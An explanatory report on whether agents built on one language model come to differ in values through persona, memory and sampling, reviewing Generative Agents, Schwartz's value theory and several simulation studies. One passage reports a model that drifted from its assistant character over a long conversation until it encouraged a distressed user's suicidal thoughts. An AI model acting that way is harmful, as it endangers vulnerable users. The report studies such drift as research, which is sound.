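# Do simulated agents built on one AI model come to differ in their values and high-stakes choices?

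## How agents built on one model come to differ

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Researchers use these models to run the inhabitants of simulated towns, social networks and economies, often with a single model running every inhabitant of a simulation. Each inhabitant is an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with its own memory and a set of actions it can take in the simulated world. Suppose two agents in one of these towns run on the same model but have different experiences over a month. One looks after a sick neighbour, and the other loses its savings to a business partner who lied. Each then learns that a close friend has been stealing from the town's relief fund, and has to report the friend or keep quiet. Do the two agents choose differently, and if so, is it because of what happened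 to them that month?

Companies run many copies of one AI model, and the blog post *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) notes that these copies have separate contexts and share no memory. A test of one copy is a fair guide to all of them if a copy's history cannot change its priorities. Otherwise, the test may become outdated as each copy's memory fills up.

### Weights, context and memory

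A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed once training ends. To produce text, the model uses the text so far (the context) to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same model can give two different answers to the same context.

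The model retains nothing after it finishes an answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the computer code that builds each prompt, processes the answer and keeps track of the agent's state. Anything the model uses from the agent's past must therefore be supplied as text each time. That text includes the persona, a written description of character that a designer assigns at the start, and material from memory, the stored text that brings the agent's history into its later decisions.

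An agent's history can be invented instead of simulated. *MemoryForge* (2026) generates a whole autobiography from a brief persona and lets an unchanged model look up the parts that suit the situation. As in most such work, the agents share identical trained weights and differ only in the text they receive. This report calls them same-model agents. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) instead gives each agent some memory of its own in trained parameters, on the grounds that written memory alone does not ensure that experience becomes a lasting part of the agent. These agents no longer share all their weights, so a difference between them would not show whether text alone can make agents differ. But the concern about written memory also applies to same-model agents, because experience can affect them only through written memory.

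### One cycle of a generative agent

Many later systems borrow from the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which ran 25 agents on a version of ChatGPT for two game days in a small simulated town named Smallville. Each agent began with one paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as an initial memory, so the persona was part of the memory store from the beginning.

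A cycle starts with observation. At each time step, the town's server sends an agent information about what is within its visual range, for instance that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee. The software stores each observation as a sentence in a long list called the memory stream, along with when it was created and when it was last used.

The list soon outgrows what a prompt can hold. Before a decision, the software scores every memory against the current situation and passes on only the top of the ranking:

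score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last used the memory. The language model rates importance when the memory forms, using whole numbers from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the situation, using the cosine of the angle between numerical representations of the two.

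This decay limits how much a month of history can affect an agent's decisions. Before rescaling, a memory keeps 89 percent of its recency score after a day without use and under 3 percent after thirty days. An event from early in the month will therefore affect a decision mainly if the model rated it important, if it closely resembles the current situation, or if the agent has retrieved it since. When a friend steals, the agent might well recall the fraud, but it is less clear that it would recall the weeks of nursing.

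The next step is reflection, which starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The software shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks which three high-level questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for insights with references to the supporting memories, and stores those insights as new memories, so later reflections can build on them. Park and colleagues give an example in which Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, has to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. With observations alone, the agent picks Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour it passes most often. With reflections, including one about Klaus's dedication to research, it picks Maria, who also does research. The two cases had the same weights and events and differed only in the text given to the model.

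The agent also plans. The model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and the hours into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The plan is also stored in the memory stream. At each step, the model receives a prompt containing a summary of the agent, the latest observation, the relevant memories and a question about whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. The answer becomes an action, the server updates the town, other agents observe the result, and the cycle repeats. Words like "remember" and "choose" are shorthand throughout; in a footnote, Park and colleagues disclaim any human-like agency.

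In this design, the same model rates the importance of an event, draws lessons from it and makes the eventual choice. An agent's history has therefore already passed through the shared weights several times before it informs a decision. If the model tends to draw the same forgiving lesson from every betrayal, two very different months may produce rather similar reflections.

### The choice as a draw

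Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, write the last step of such a cycle as a random draw. If one keeps the situation apart from the rest of the text, it looks like this:

a ~ p(a | x, c)

Here a is the action, x is the situation, c is the text the harness assembles from persona and memory, and p is the probability the model assigns to each action. The weights determine the function p, but they do not appear as a variable because they are fixed.

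The agent that nursed its neighbour has context c₁, and the agent that lost its savings has context c₂. Both face the same situation x, involving the friend and the relief fund. They share weights and, we assume, sampling settings, so their choices a are drawn from p(a | x, c₁) and p(a | x, c₂), where p is the same.

If c₁ and c₂ are identical, the two distributions are too, and any difference between the agents' answers comes from the random draw. If the model gives reporting a probability of 0.9, two such agents will disagree in 18 percent of trials. This is one reason a single answer from each agent is weak evidence of whether they differ.

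If c₁ and c₂ differ, the distributions may or may not differ. In some situations p could barely depend on c, so that the model assigns reporting a probability of about 0.9 whatever happened during the month. Only c can make the agents differ in this formula. Whether they come to differ in their values, roughly in how they stably rank competing goods, therefore depends on how much p changes when one history replaces another in high-stakes situations.

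Random sampling can affect an agent's later choices as well as its current one, because an action changes the world, the agent observes the change, and the observation enters its memory. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of fifty agents ten times with identical personas and schedules and empty memories, so the runs could diverge only through sampling and the resulting timing of turns. In an average run, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs settled into sustained contact, meaning at least seven consecutive hours of it. Across the ten runs, 544 different pairs did so at least once, but only 23 did so in four or more runs. Those 23 are still nearly twice the number expected from how sociable each agent is, so the starting conditions had some influence on who befriended whom, though much of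 it was due to chance.

An agent's persona and memories clearly affect its measured personality. Alisch and colleagues gave agents another agent's memory while keeping their own personas, and the recipients' scores on a personality battery with 105 measures moved about 60 percent of the way toward the donor's. Swapping personas while keeping memories had an effect of about the same size. However, all twenty pairs used the same donor, which had a strongly authoritarian persona, and a milder donor might have shifted the recipients much less. Personality scores are also only indirect evidence of how an agent would decide what to do about a friend who steals.

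### The default that all the agents share

Before any persona or history is added, p depends on training. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text on a huge scale, and it can then continue the words of almost any character. Post-training teaches it to play one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. The result is a model default, the choice the model makes without a persona or history. Developers use much the same notion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines default behaviours as how its model Claude behaves "absent other instructions", and allows businesses to add a persona.

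The default extends to questions of value. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models through post-training and asked them 550 questions on eleven contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. After fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations, one model was neutral on immigration 38 percentage points more often, and nearly all of that rise came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was fine-tuned on a synthetic set of instructions instead, it hardly became more neutral, but it took the supportive side 15 points more often. The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of responses of which annotators preferred one. It usually changed little, apparently because the two responses in a pair tend to express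 nearly the same values. This stage could also shift the model when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with clearly contrasting values.

The study measured stances in written answers from models far smaller than the current leading ones, and the models never had to act on those stances. Still, it shows that the choice of training data can set a model's leanings before any agent is built on it, and every agent in a simulation built on that model starts with those leanings. If both agents in the example report their friend, the most likely explanation may be that the model favours reporting by default and neither agent's experiences during the month were enough to override that.

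Conversation can move a model away from its default assistant character. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how close a model is to that character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near it, while users' emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own nature drew the models away. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The model's weights had not changed, so the accumulated text alone altered a high-stakes response. These results suggest that a month of emotional conversations might move an agent further from its default character than a month of routine tasks would. But a model that drifts from its usual character has not necessarily acquired another stable set of priorities,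 and this drift happened within one conversation, with no memory store to carry it into the next.

### The differences that are easy to find

Simulations readily produce agents that differ in their routines, acquaintances, topics of conversation and tone. In Smallville, the share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74 in two days. News that one resident was running for mayor spread from one agent to eight, and news of a Valentine's Day party spread from one to thirteen. Some agents discovered the bar and started having lunch there instead of at the cafe.

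Such changes are mostly superficial and leave an agent's priorities as they were. An agent that eats at the bar and knows twenty people could be just as willing to report the friend who steals as one that eats at the cafe and knows five. Two agents with the same manners and the same friends might also make different choices about the relief fund. The interviews in Smallville could not have shown whether agents' priorities differed. Park and colleagues asked 25 questions about the agents' identities, memories, plans, reactions and reflections, and human evaluators ranked the answers by how believable they were. The most serious question was about a fire in the street, and none of the questions made an agent give up one good thing for another.

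In one case something closer to a preference did change, and the shared default seems to have contributed. Isabella Rodriguez, who organised the party, received suggestions from other agents that did not fit its character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. It rarely turned one down, and it later said it had a strong interest in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, made the agents too polite and cooperative in general. If so, Isabella's new taste came from its history, but its readiness to adopt other agents' tastes came from the model, and its neighbours had the same readiness.

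*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) distinguishes simulations like Smallville, whose designers write each persona by hand, from simulations in which the agents start identical and diverge through interaction. In Smallville, Klaus cares about gentrification and Isabella about hospitality largely because their opening paragraphs made them a sociology student and a cafe owner. If they had disagreed over a moral question at the end of the second day, those paragraphs would have explained the disagreement as well as anything that happened during the simulation.

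Some differences in behaviour also come from what an agent knows. Twelve agents heard about Isabella's party, and five came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments, such as a painter with a show to prepare. Four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The remaining residents had never heard of the party, so their absence doesn't show whether they would have put it ahead of their work.

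## What would count as a difference in values

Researchers need a testable definition of a difference in values to tell when a difference in behaviour, such as missing Isabella's party, counts as one.

### Goals that hold across situations

The psychologist Schwartz defines values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Norms and attitudes are narrower, since they usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. For example, disliking one bank is an attitude, while wanting to protect what one has from any threat, whether a bank, a flood or a stranger, is a value. Schwartz's theory has ten values, which people in all cultures recognise, though individuals rank them differently. They are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

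The theory places the ten values on a circle because pursuing one value helps with some of the others and gets in the way of the rest. Power and achievement are neighbours. Benevolence is on the far side from both, since seeking success for oneself tends to obstruct helping people who need it. An experience that makes a person care more about one value should therefore also tend to make them care more about the neighbouring values and less about the opposite ones.

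A choice shows which of two values matters more to an agent only when the agent cannot act on both. People pursue opposing values through different acts at different times (Schwartz, 2022). An agent that helps its neighbour and also saves money has therefore not shown which matters more to it.

A value difference between two agents is then a stable difference in how they rank competing goods, shown across unrelated situations when their information is the same. In the notation used earlier, take two goods A and B, and a situation x in which an agent can serve only one of them. For agents with contexts c₁ and c₂, the gap in that situation is

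d(x) = p(A | x, c₁) − p(A | x, c₂)

The agents rank A and B differently if x supplies every fact that matters and d(x) both keeps the same sign over most of a varied set of situations and is larger than sampling noise would produce. If d is 0.4 for loans and about zero for everything else, the agents differ over loans. If both agents choose A with a probability of about 0.99, d will be near zero even if their values differ, so the set has to include situations in which the model is less certain.

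This definition leaves out Schwartz's claim that values become infused with feeling once activated. Choices cannot show whether an agent feels anything. Anyone who thinks feeling is essential to valuing can substitute "difference in ranking" for "value difference" with little effect on the rest of the report.

### Five reasons to choose differently

In the earlier example of the friend who steals from the relief fund, one agent might report the friend while another keeps quiet. A difference in values is only one of at least five possible explanations.

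The agents might differ only in style. If the options are "denounce the thief in the square" and "have a quiet word", an agent with a blunt manner may pick the denunciation because it sounds like the agent's earlier speech. Wording both options more plainly would remove this effect. Style also makes free text harder to score. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) draws on 300,000 real conversations and places Claude's responses on four axes, each between two groups of values, such as emotional warmth and rigour. The axes are a sensible way to describe the values a model expresses, but a model could move toward warmth by softening its tone while giving the same advice.

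Agents may also choose differently out of habit. An agent whose memory contains thirty entries about taking the day's accounts to the treasurer may take the evidence there too, only because the model continues the pattern in its context. Such a difference should disappear in a setting where the routine doesn't apply.

The agents may also hold different beliefs. One may think the fund can spare the money, while the other thinks families will go hungry. Giving both the same facts, in a form they both accept, should remove this kind of difference.

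Attachment to a particular person is harder to separate from a value. Schwartz distinguishes benevolence, concern for the people one is in frequent contact with, from universalism, concern for everyone. An agent that would protect any close friend at the fund's expense holds a value, because it ranks benevolence above universalism, whereas one that would protect only Maria is attached to her in particular. Replacing Maria with an equally close friend would distinguish the two explanations, although designing such a friend is a separate problem.

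The remaining explanation is that the agents rank goods differently. Ruling out other causes is only weak evidence for this, because the researcher may have missed one. The evidence is considerably stronger if the same rankings also appear in situations where friends and funds don't affect the choice.

### The refused loan

Suppose a borrower took an agent's savings and left town. A month later, a farmer asks the agent for 100 coins to buy seed, and the agent refuses. Another agent, which nobody has cheated, grants the same request.

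A small model shows how this could happen without any difference in values. Let q be the probability of repayment as the lender sees it, and suppose that the farmer returns either all of the money or none. Let b be what the farmer's harvest is worth to the lender, in coins. Lending costs 100(1 − q) coins on average, so a lender that weighs average gains against average losses will lend when

b > 100(1 − q)

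Suppose b is 10 for both agents. The cheated agent has learned to expect fraud and puts q at 0.6, so it expects to lose 40 coins and refuses to lend. The other agent puts q at 0.95, expects to lose 5, and lends. They care equally about the farmer but disagree about how likely borrowers are to repay.

A researcher can then tell both agents that 95 percent of farmers repay. If the cheated agent now lends, the two agents differed in their beliefs about repayment. If it still refuses, its b is below 5 within this model, meaning that it gives the farmer's need less weight relative to its own money. The researcher can also vary the stated probability between probes to find the point at which each agent starts to lend. Agents that differ only in belief should start at the same stated probability.

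Any gap that remains may still not be a difference in values. An agent that has been cheated once may also doubt the stated probability, in which case the agents differ in what they believe. It would help to ask each agent what probability it relied on, or to have the town's bank guarantee the loan so that the farmer's honesty doesn't matter. The cheated agent is also poorer, and 100 coins out of 150 is a larger sacrifice than 100 out of 1,000, so the two agents should have equal savings when the farmer asks for the loan. The cheated agent may also have stored a rule against lending after the fraud and applied it ever since.

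A dislike of risk is the most interesting of the remaining explanations because it may itself be a value. According to Schwartz, people usually come to care more about values they can easily attain and less about those that circumstances block. Security and power are exceptions, since people who have lived through economic hardship and upheaval rate both as more important. If fraud affected an agent as hardship affects people, the agent should rank security higher and, according to Schwartz's circle of values, care less about novelty and independence. It might then turn down a place on an expedition to an unmapped valley, a decision that involves neither loans nor honesty. An agent that refuses to lend to the farmer but joins the expedition and gives away its tools probably differs in its attitude to lending rather than in its values.

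Reading the agent's memory is a poor substitute for these probes, because a sentence stored there is weak evidence of a value. After the fraud, the reflection step might have stored "people who ask for money lie", which is a belief, or "my savings come first", which is a priority. In *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents compete for water, and each has a written profile of its values and moral boundaries that it can revise when it reflects. Ng and colleagues measure how far the profile moves, but they caution that a revision does not by itself show a persistent value or a change in action. The simulated world does not enforce the boundaries, so an agent can write that it will never attack and then attack. Both people and models also act only loosely in line with the values they report in questionnaires.

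### An agent acting a part

Suppose the agent refuses the farmer because its persona describes a miser. The evidence suggests that an agent playing a part stays in character even outside the scenes the part was written for.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. They had two language models write actions that express each of Schwartz's ten values, and turned these into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one condition, a model had to choose the option that best fitted a named value. Four models averaged 88.7 percent accuracy on this task, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In the other, the model had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Accuracy fell most for Gemini, but only by 3.9 percent on average and by 6.6 percent for achievement.

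Huang and colleagues interpret the fall as resistance to role-play. It might also have happened because the instruction was less direct, since a person who prizes achievement would not always take the most ambitious option. In either case, a short instruction was enough to make the models favour an assigned value in thousands of unrelated situations. Consistency across situations therefore cannot show that an agent is doing more than playing a role.

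Another test is to end the part the agent is playing. An actor who plays a miser can tip generously after the show, and an agent might return to the model's defaults once the harness announces that the scene is over. This test won't always separate parts from values, because post-training also teaches the model to play a character, the assistant. An agent's history might also work as a part, since the model could infer from the story of the fraud that its character is now bitter and act as a bitter person would. As long as nothing ends the story, the agent's choices would look the same as if it had learned something from the fraud.

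A test can establish which text produces an agent's ranking of priorities. If a researcher moves the persona to another agent and that agent then makes the miserly choices, the difference came from the designer who wrote the persona. It may be a real difference in priorities, but it isn't evidence that experience can create one.

### A value that lasts while a memory is in view

A request for a loan resembles the fraud closely enough for the software to retrieve that memory, and the agent refuses. But the software may not retrieve it when the agent is deciding whether to go out in a storm to look for a missing child, and the agent then makes the same choice it would have made without the fraud.

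A researcher can test whether the memory is able to change the agent's ranking of goods at all by placing it in the prompt for the storm, the expedition and the relief fund, whether or not the software would have retrieved it. Testing whether the memory changes the ranking as the agent normally runs requires leaving the retrieval system alone. A memory could change the ranking in the first test and still have almost no effect in an ordinary month. The agent would then be cautious about loans but otherwise indistinguishable from its neighbours, and that caution would be closer to an attitude than to a value.

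The design of the harness can change this result. In MICROVERSE, each decision prompt includes the agent's original and current profiles, so a revised priority appears in every later prompt. If the software writes the lesson of the fraud into such a profile, the lesson can affect the agent's decisions about the storm as well as the loan. So two agents with the same weights and the same experiences could differ in values under one memory system but not under another.

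### Is a disposition that depends on text a value at all?

There is a case for counting a difference in agents' memories as a difference in values. Schwartz describes values as goals that people rank and that guide their choices, which doesn't require the values to be stored in a particular way. A person's values must also be stored somewhere, and brain damage can alter them. Human values don't operate all the time either. Schwartz writes that values influence action when they are relevant in the context, and so likely to be activated, and when they are important to the person. Retrieving a memory looks something like activation.

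The comparison is weak in one respect, because a person who values honesty still ranks it highly while thinking about something else. When an agent's memory of the fraud is out of view, the priority exists only as a sentence in a database, which has no effect until the software selects it. Anyone who can edit the database can also reverse the priority in a second or remove it by deleting one line, so it seems a poor guiding principle for a life.

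A deeper objection is that all the agents may share one disposition, to do what the character in the text would do. The cheated agent and its neighbour would then have the same values but different information about whom they are playing, much as two copies of a chess program have the same aim in different positions. This is consistent with everything known about how the agents work. But the same reasoning would rule out most differences in values between people. Identical twins could be said to share a single rule for turning experience into choices, and therefore to have the same values however differently they live. That description may be true of the rule, but it omits what someone dealing with either twin would want to know.

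If the ranking holds across unrelated situations while the memory system runs as usual, it seems reasonable to attribute the value to the agent, meaning the model together with its harness and memory, even if the model itself doesn't have that value. This convention is also useful for anyone who oversees many copies of one model, because they have to anticipate how each copy will act with the memory it has.

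### The fixed-priorities argument

Two lines of reasoning lead to opposite expectations about what histories can do. One holds that shared training fixes an agent's priorities, and that context changes only their expression:

1. Training gives a model a ranking of competing goods that guides its choices across a wide range of situations.
2. Same-model agents share the weights that contain this ranking.
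3. An agent's context supplies facts, a role and a manner of speaking, and does not change the weights.
4. Whatever leaves the weights unchanged leaves the ranking unchanged.

It follows that agents with different histories may differ in how they talk and what they believe, but will rank goods the same way. Premises 2 and 3 are true of same-model agents by definition, so the dispute is over premises 1 and 4.

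Developers aim for something like premise 1. Anthropic describes a single set of intended values for its mainline Claude models, while acknowledging that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect them. Results from Huang and colleagues also lend the premise some support. They scored ten models from American and Chinese companies by how often each chose actions expressing each value, and every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. Correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If models from different companies agree this closely, one might expect agents built on the same model to agree at least as closely.

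The data don't fully support that inference. Each profile averages over thousands of questions, so two models' profiles could correlate almost perfectly even if the models disagreed on many individual dilemmas. Some of the variation among people is due to chance, because each person answered only about 107 questions. Most importantly, the models had no persona or history in this part of the study, so the result describes their defaults, not how much such text could change them. Even these defaults varied by subject, with choices about relationships and ethics forming one cluster and choices about work, money and education forming another.

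A harder test of premise 1 is whether training carries over to situations unlike those it covered. Lindsey, writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, training may produce separate tendencies for different situations instead of one ranking, and those tendencies may not cover a month in a simulated town.

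This damages premise 1, though less than it first appears. Lindsey's remark is an overall judgement in a statement of research priorities, and it concerns alignment training specifically. Where that training doesn't carry over, the agents could all still fall back on the same tendencies from earlier training and so keep agreeing. There is also evidence that some training does carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten faults such as deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these methods were the best found in a search, and reducing a known fault is a more limited task than setting how a model ranks loyalty against fairness. Premise 1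 probably holds for some conflicts between goods and fails for others.

Premise 4 is even weaker, because the role-play condition changed which values the models acted on without changing their weights. A defender can answer that the models' real priority was to follow the instruction. But the defender is then back to saying that the agents share one disposition to play whatever character the text describes, and can no longer predict that they will choose alike.

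### The conditioning argument

The opposing argument begins with the formula for a choice:

1. Every choice is a draw from p(a | x, c), and the model computes p from the whole context.
2. An agent's ranking of goods is a pattern in such choices and nothing further.
3. No part of the model holds priorities where the context cannot affect their influence on a choice.

So a change of context can alter the ranking, just as it can alter the tone.

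The word "can" matters because p may still depend very little on c. Premise 3 rules out protection built into the architecture, but training might create something with a similar effect. In Lu and colleagues' case, a long conversation led a model to encourage suicidal thoughts, so no such protection is complete. The case does not show how often ordinary histories overcome that protection, or whether they leave a stable new ranking. The two arguments therefore differ over how much a history changes p.

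### What each argument predicts

| Test | If training fixes priorities | If context shapes priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Both lenders accept the same probability of repayment and have equal savings | The gap closes | Some of the gap can remain |
| Agents face unrelated conflicts between the same two goods, with equal information | Choices agree, apart from sampling noise | Differences keep the same direction |
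| Two agents exchange memories | Beliefs and tone move with the memories, and rankings stay put | Rankings move too |
| Histories become longer or harsher | Rankings stay together | Rankings move further apart, at least up to a point |
| Agents begin with opposed personas | Choices drift back toward the model default | Choices can stay away from the default |

Deleting an agent's persona and memory would not help decide between the two arguments. Nothing else distinguishes the agents, so under either argument the agent should return to the model's default. One clear, repeatable difference in rankings would refute the fixed-priorities argument as a general claim, but failing to find one would not confirm it, because the agents' histories may have been too mild.

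Ng and colleagues hypothesise that agents with ruthless personas will add constraints that protect others more often than helpful agents add antisocial ones. Post-training could produce this pattern by pulling every agent toward the same default. But they point out that scarcity could also produce it, as could a prompt that repeatedly asks agents to compare their old and new profiles. Telling these causes apart requires an otherwise identical condition without personas, which they had not yet run.

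Lindsey's observation suggests that agents will agree on questions that training has settled and differ on others. Both agents from the simulated town might then refuse to poison a well, whatever their month had been like, but still disagree about the friend and the relief fund.

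## What existing simulations have measured

A direct test would give agents with the same model and persona different histories, then put them all in the same situations, including high-stakes ones. Among simulations that don't write a history directly into the prompt, the closest each do only part of this. Some start with identical agents but measure only personality. Others let agents rob each other or die of thirst, but give them different personas from the start.

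### Identical agents and a personality test

One of the older studies is now mainly of historical interest. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) ran ten agents on a small Llama 2 model from July 2023. The agents started with no personas or memories, and differed only in their names and their positions on an empty 50-by-50 grid. At each of 100 steps, every agent messaged any agents within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation, and decided whether to move. This summary was the agent's only memory.

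Takata and colleagues gave each agent the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator before the first step and after the last. This 93-question questionnaire sorts people into sixteen types using four either-or scales. At the start, nine agents came out as INFJ (introverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) and one as INTJ, which has thinking in place of feeling. At the end, the agents fell into five types, with four ISTJ, three ENTJ, and one each of ESTJ, ESFJ and ISFJ. Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents developed their own personalities by communicating with each other.

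Sorting agents into types exaggerates the change, though. On three of the four scales, the agents' initial answers were split almost evenly, so changing a few answers could change an agent's type. One agent had a different type from the others before the simulation began, although it differed from them only in name and position.

The agents also changed in similar ways. None kept its original type, seven moved from intuition to sensing, and eight moved from feeling to thinking. One likely reason is that all their prompts changed in the same way. At the start, each prompt stated that the agent had no memory. By the end, agent 0's memory described an alliance with rotating leaders and regular check-ins that was looking for hidden treasure. The grid was empty, and agent 0 had invented the treasure at step 10. A model that has just read about plans and check-ins may well pick the more practical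 answer on a questionnaire, whatever the agent's priorities are.

Takata and colleagues also varied how far messages could travel, with ten runs at each distance. More types appeared when agents could exchange messages than when they couldn't, which is the study's best evidence that interaction matters. But several types appeared even without messages. An isolated agent still rewrites its memory a hundred times, and each rewrite is partly random.

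The study does not report giving the same agent the test several times with the same memory, which would show how much of the remaining difference is sampling noise. The questionnaire itself may have added little noise, since eight agents with empty memories gave identical answers to all 93 questions at the start. But this may not hold once the agents have memories. An agent that rewrites its memory at every step might also have one type at step 99 and another at step 100.

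Even a perfectly reliable result would be weak evidence about values. The questions concern habits, such as acting quickly without thinking, and include no moral dilemmas. Nothing on the grid was scarce either, so no action required an agent to give anything up.

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* also starts with identical agents, but stores each agent's disposition in a table of probabilities for moving between states such as calm, alert and impulsive. The agent's reflections edit this table. The main evidence that agents diverge comes from a prototype without a language model. In the later experiments, a language model turns differences between the tables into different self-descriptions. This is weak evidence that experience could create such differences through text alone.

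### Agents that hear other opinions

Other researchers have altered what agents experience instead of waiting for their experiences to diverge. In *AFSPP*, He and Zhang (2024) put three GPT-4 agents in a simulated café: a student named Anty who wants to create computer games, Anty's partner Agnes, and a coffee-brewing robot named Qunit. They could, for example, instruct Qunit to tell the others that coffee tastes bad. They measured Anty's preferences by how often it took each action, and repeated each experiment ten times.

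Counting actions improves on asking agents to describe themselves. He and Zhang found that an agent's preferences depended most on making plans, on the sensations that followed an action, and on other agents' subjective opinions. Actions also had small drawbacks, since a coffee gave the agent Anty 7 points of energy but took away 5 points of happiness.

But a choice of drink is hardly high-stakes, and the change may be in what Anty believes. An agent that hears that coffee is bitter, and then finds it bitter, has learned something about coffee and may still want the same things. He and Zhang also used a questionnaire on dark personality traits, and concluded that negative social information and the lack of an identity contribute to such traits. These traits are closer to morality than a taste for coffee is, but a questionnaire score doesn't establish that the agent would treat anyone worse.

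A public controversy is closer to a conflict between values. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had thirty GPT-4o agents spend 21 steps in a community considering a waste incineration plant. Ten agents were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. In four conditions, a new resident argued for one side, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other three, the agents had no contact with anyone, talked only among themselves, or received the emotional appeals for economic growth in isolation. Each condition had ten runs. At the end, agents rated their position from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection), with 4 as neutral.

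On average, the initially neutral agents ended on the environmental side of the neutral point, 4, in every condition. Their mean was 5.70 after the factual environmental campaign and 4.19 after the emotional economic one. It was 4.69 with no conversation and no campaign, so other agents' arguments cannot explain that lean, which probably comes from the model's default. The economic campaigns left the neutral agents' average closer to 4 than no contact did, but didn't bring it over to the economic side.

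Agents in the condition without contact ended an average of 0.84 points from their assigned positions, compared with 0.97 when agents talked among themselves and 1.30 after the most effective campaign. Nearly two thirds of the largest average shift therefore appeared without any social experience.

Zhang and colleagues also examined individual answers in a separate set of interviews. After the emotional economic campaign, eight of the ten environmental advocates had lowered their stated position from 7 to 6 and rated their trust in the newcomer at 3 out of 7. They accepted that jobs mattered but disliked the newcomer's divisive approach, and they still ranked the environment above jobs. Zhang and colleagues call this selective stance accommodation.

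The move from 7 to 6 might also reflect a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. All ten supporters of economic growth moved as well, and one went from 1 to 3 after hearing a campaign for its own side. Eight advocates gave the same two ratings. They had the same assigned stance but had taken part in different conversations, so their answers would probably have varied more if those conversations had given them different priorities.

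How far agents moved depended more on the model than on the campaign. Across the four campaigns, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by an average of 0.13 to 0.20 points, those on GPT-4o by 0.90 to 1.33, and those on Llama 3.1 8B by about 2. Each model and campaign pairing had only one set of interviews, but these ranges are far apart. A finding that agents are stubborn or easily persuaded may therefore hold for only one model.

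Zhang and colleagues also followed ten agents in a café for 75 steps. Mason, who worked there, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps. In the last 25 steps they exchanged 25 messages, more than any other pair. They discussed how the group should coordinate, and Jonas kept objecting that too much structure could get in the way. Frequent contact is therefore poor evidence that two agents agree, let alone that they share values. The partnership is a surface difference, and it comes from a single run in which the researchers had staged a confrontation at step 51. Mason and Jonas might not pair up in another run, since the same pairs rarely formed in the repeated runs of Alisch and colleagues.

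The agents' opinions had no consequences for them in either simulation. No resident lost a job or lived with the plant's smoke because of the rating it gave.

### Assigned values that never take hold

If the model default can move neutral agents before they talk to anyone, it might also override values written explicitly into a persona. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested this with about 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

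The agents argued in pairs about topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Each took part in about six conversations. After each conversation, the model summarised it in the agent's memory, including any change of stance and its likely effect on the agent's values. Another language model then used the conversations to place each agent on the two scales.

Most agents did not express their assigned values even at the start. In the first two conversations, when memory could have had little effect, the judge rated 44.2 percent of GPT-4o agents, 44.6 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and 32.1 percent of Gemma 4 E4B agents as faithful to their persona. Under a more lenient rule that also accepted a balanced position, the share was 52.5 percent for GPT-4o and below half for the other two models. Later drift was much less common, at 1.9, 3.9 and 6.4 percent respectively under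 the strict rule.

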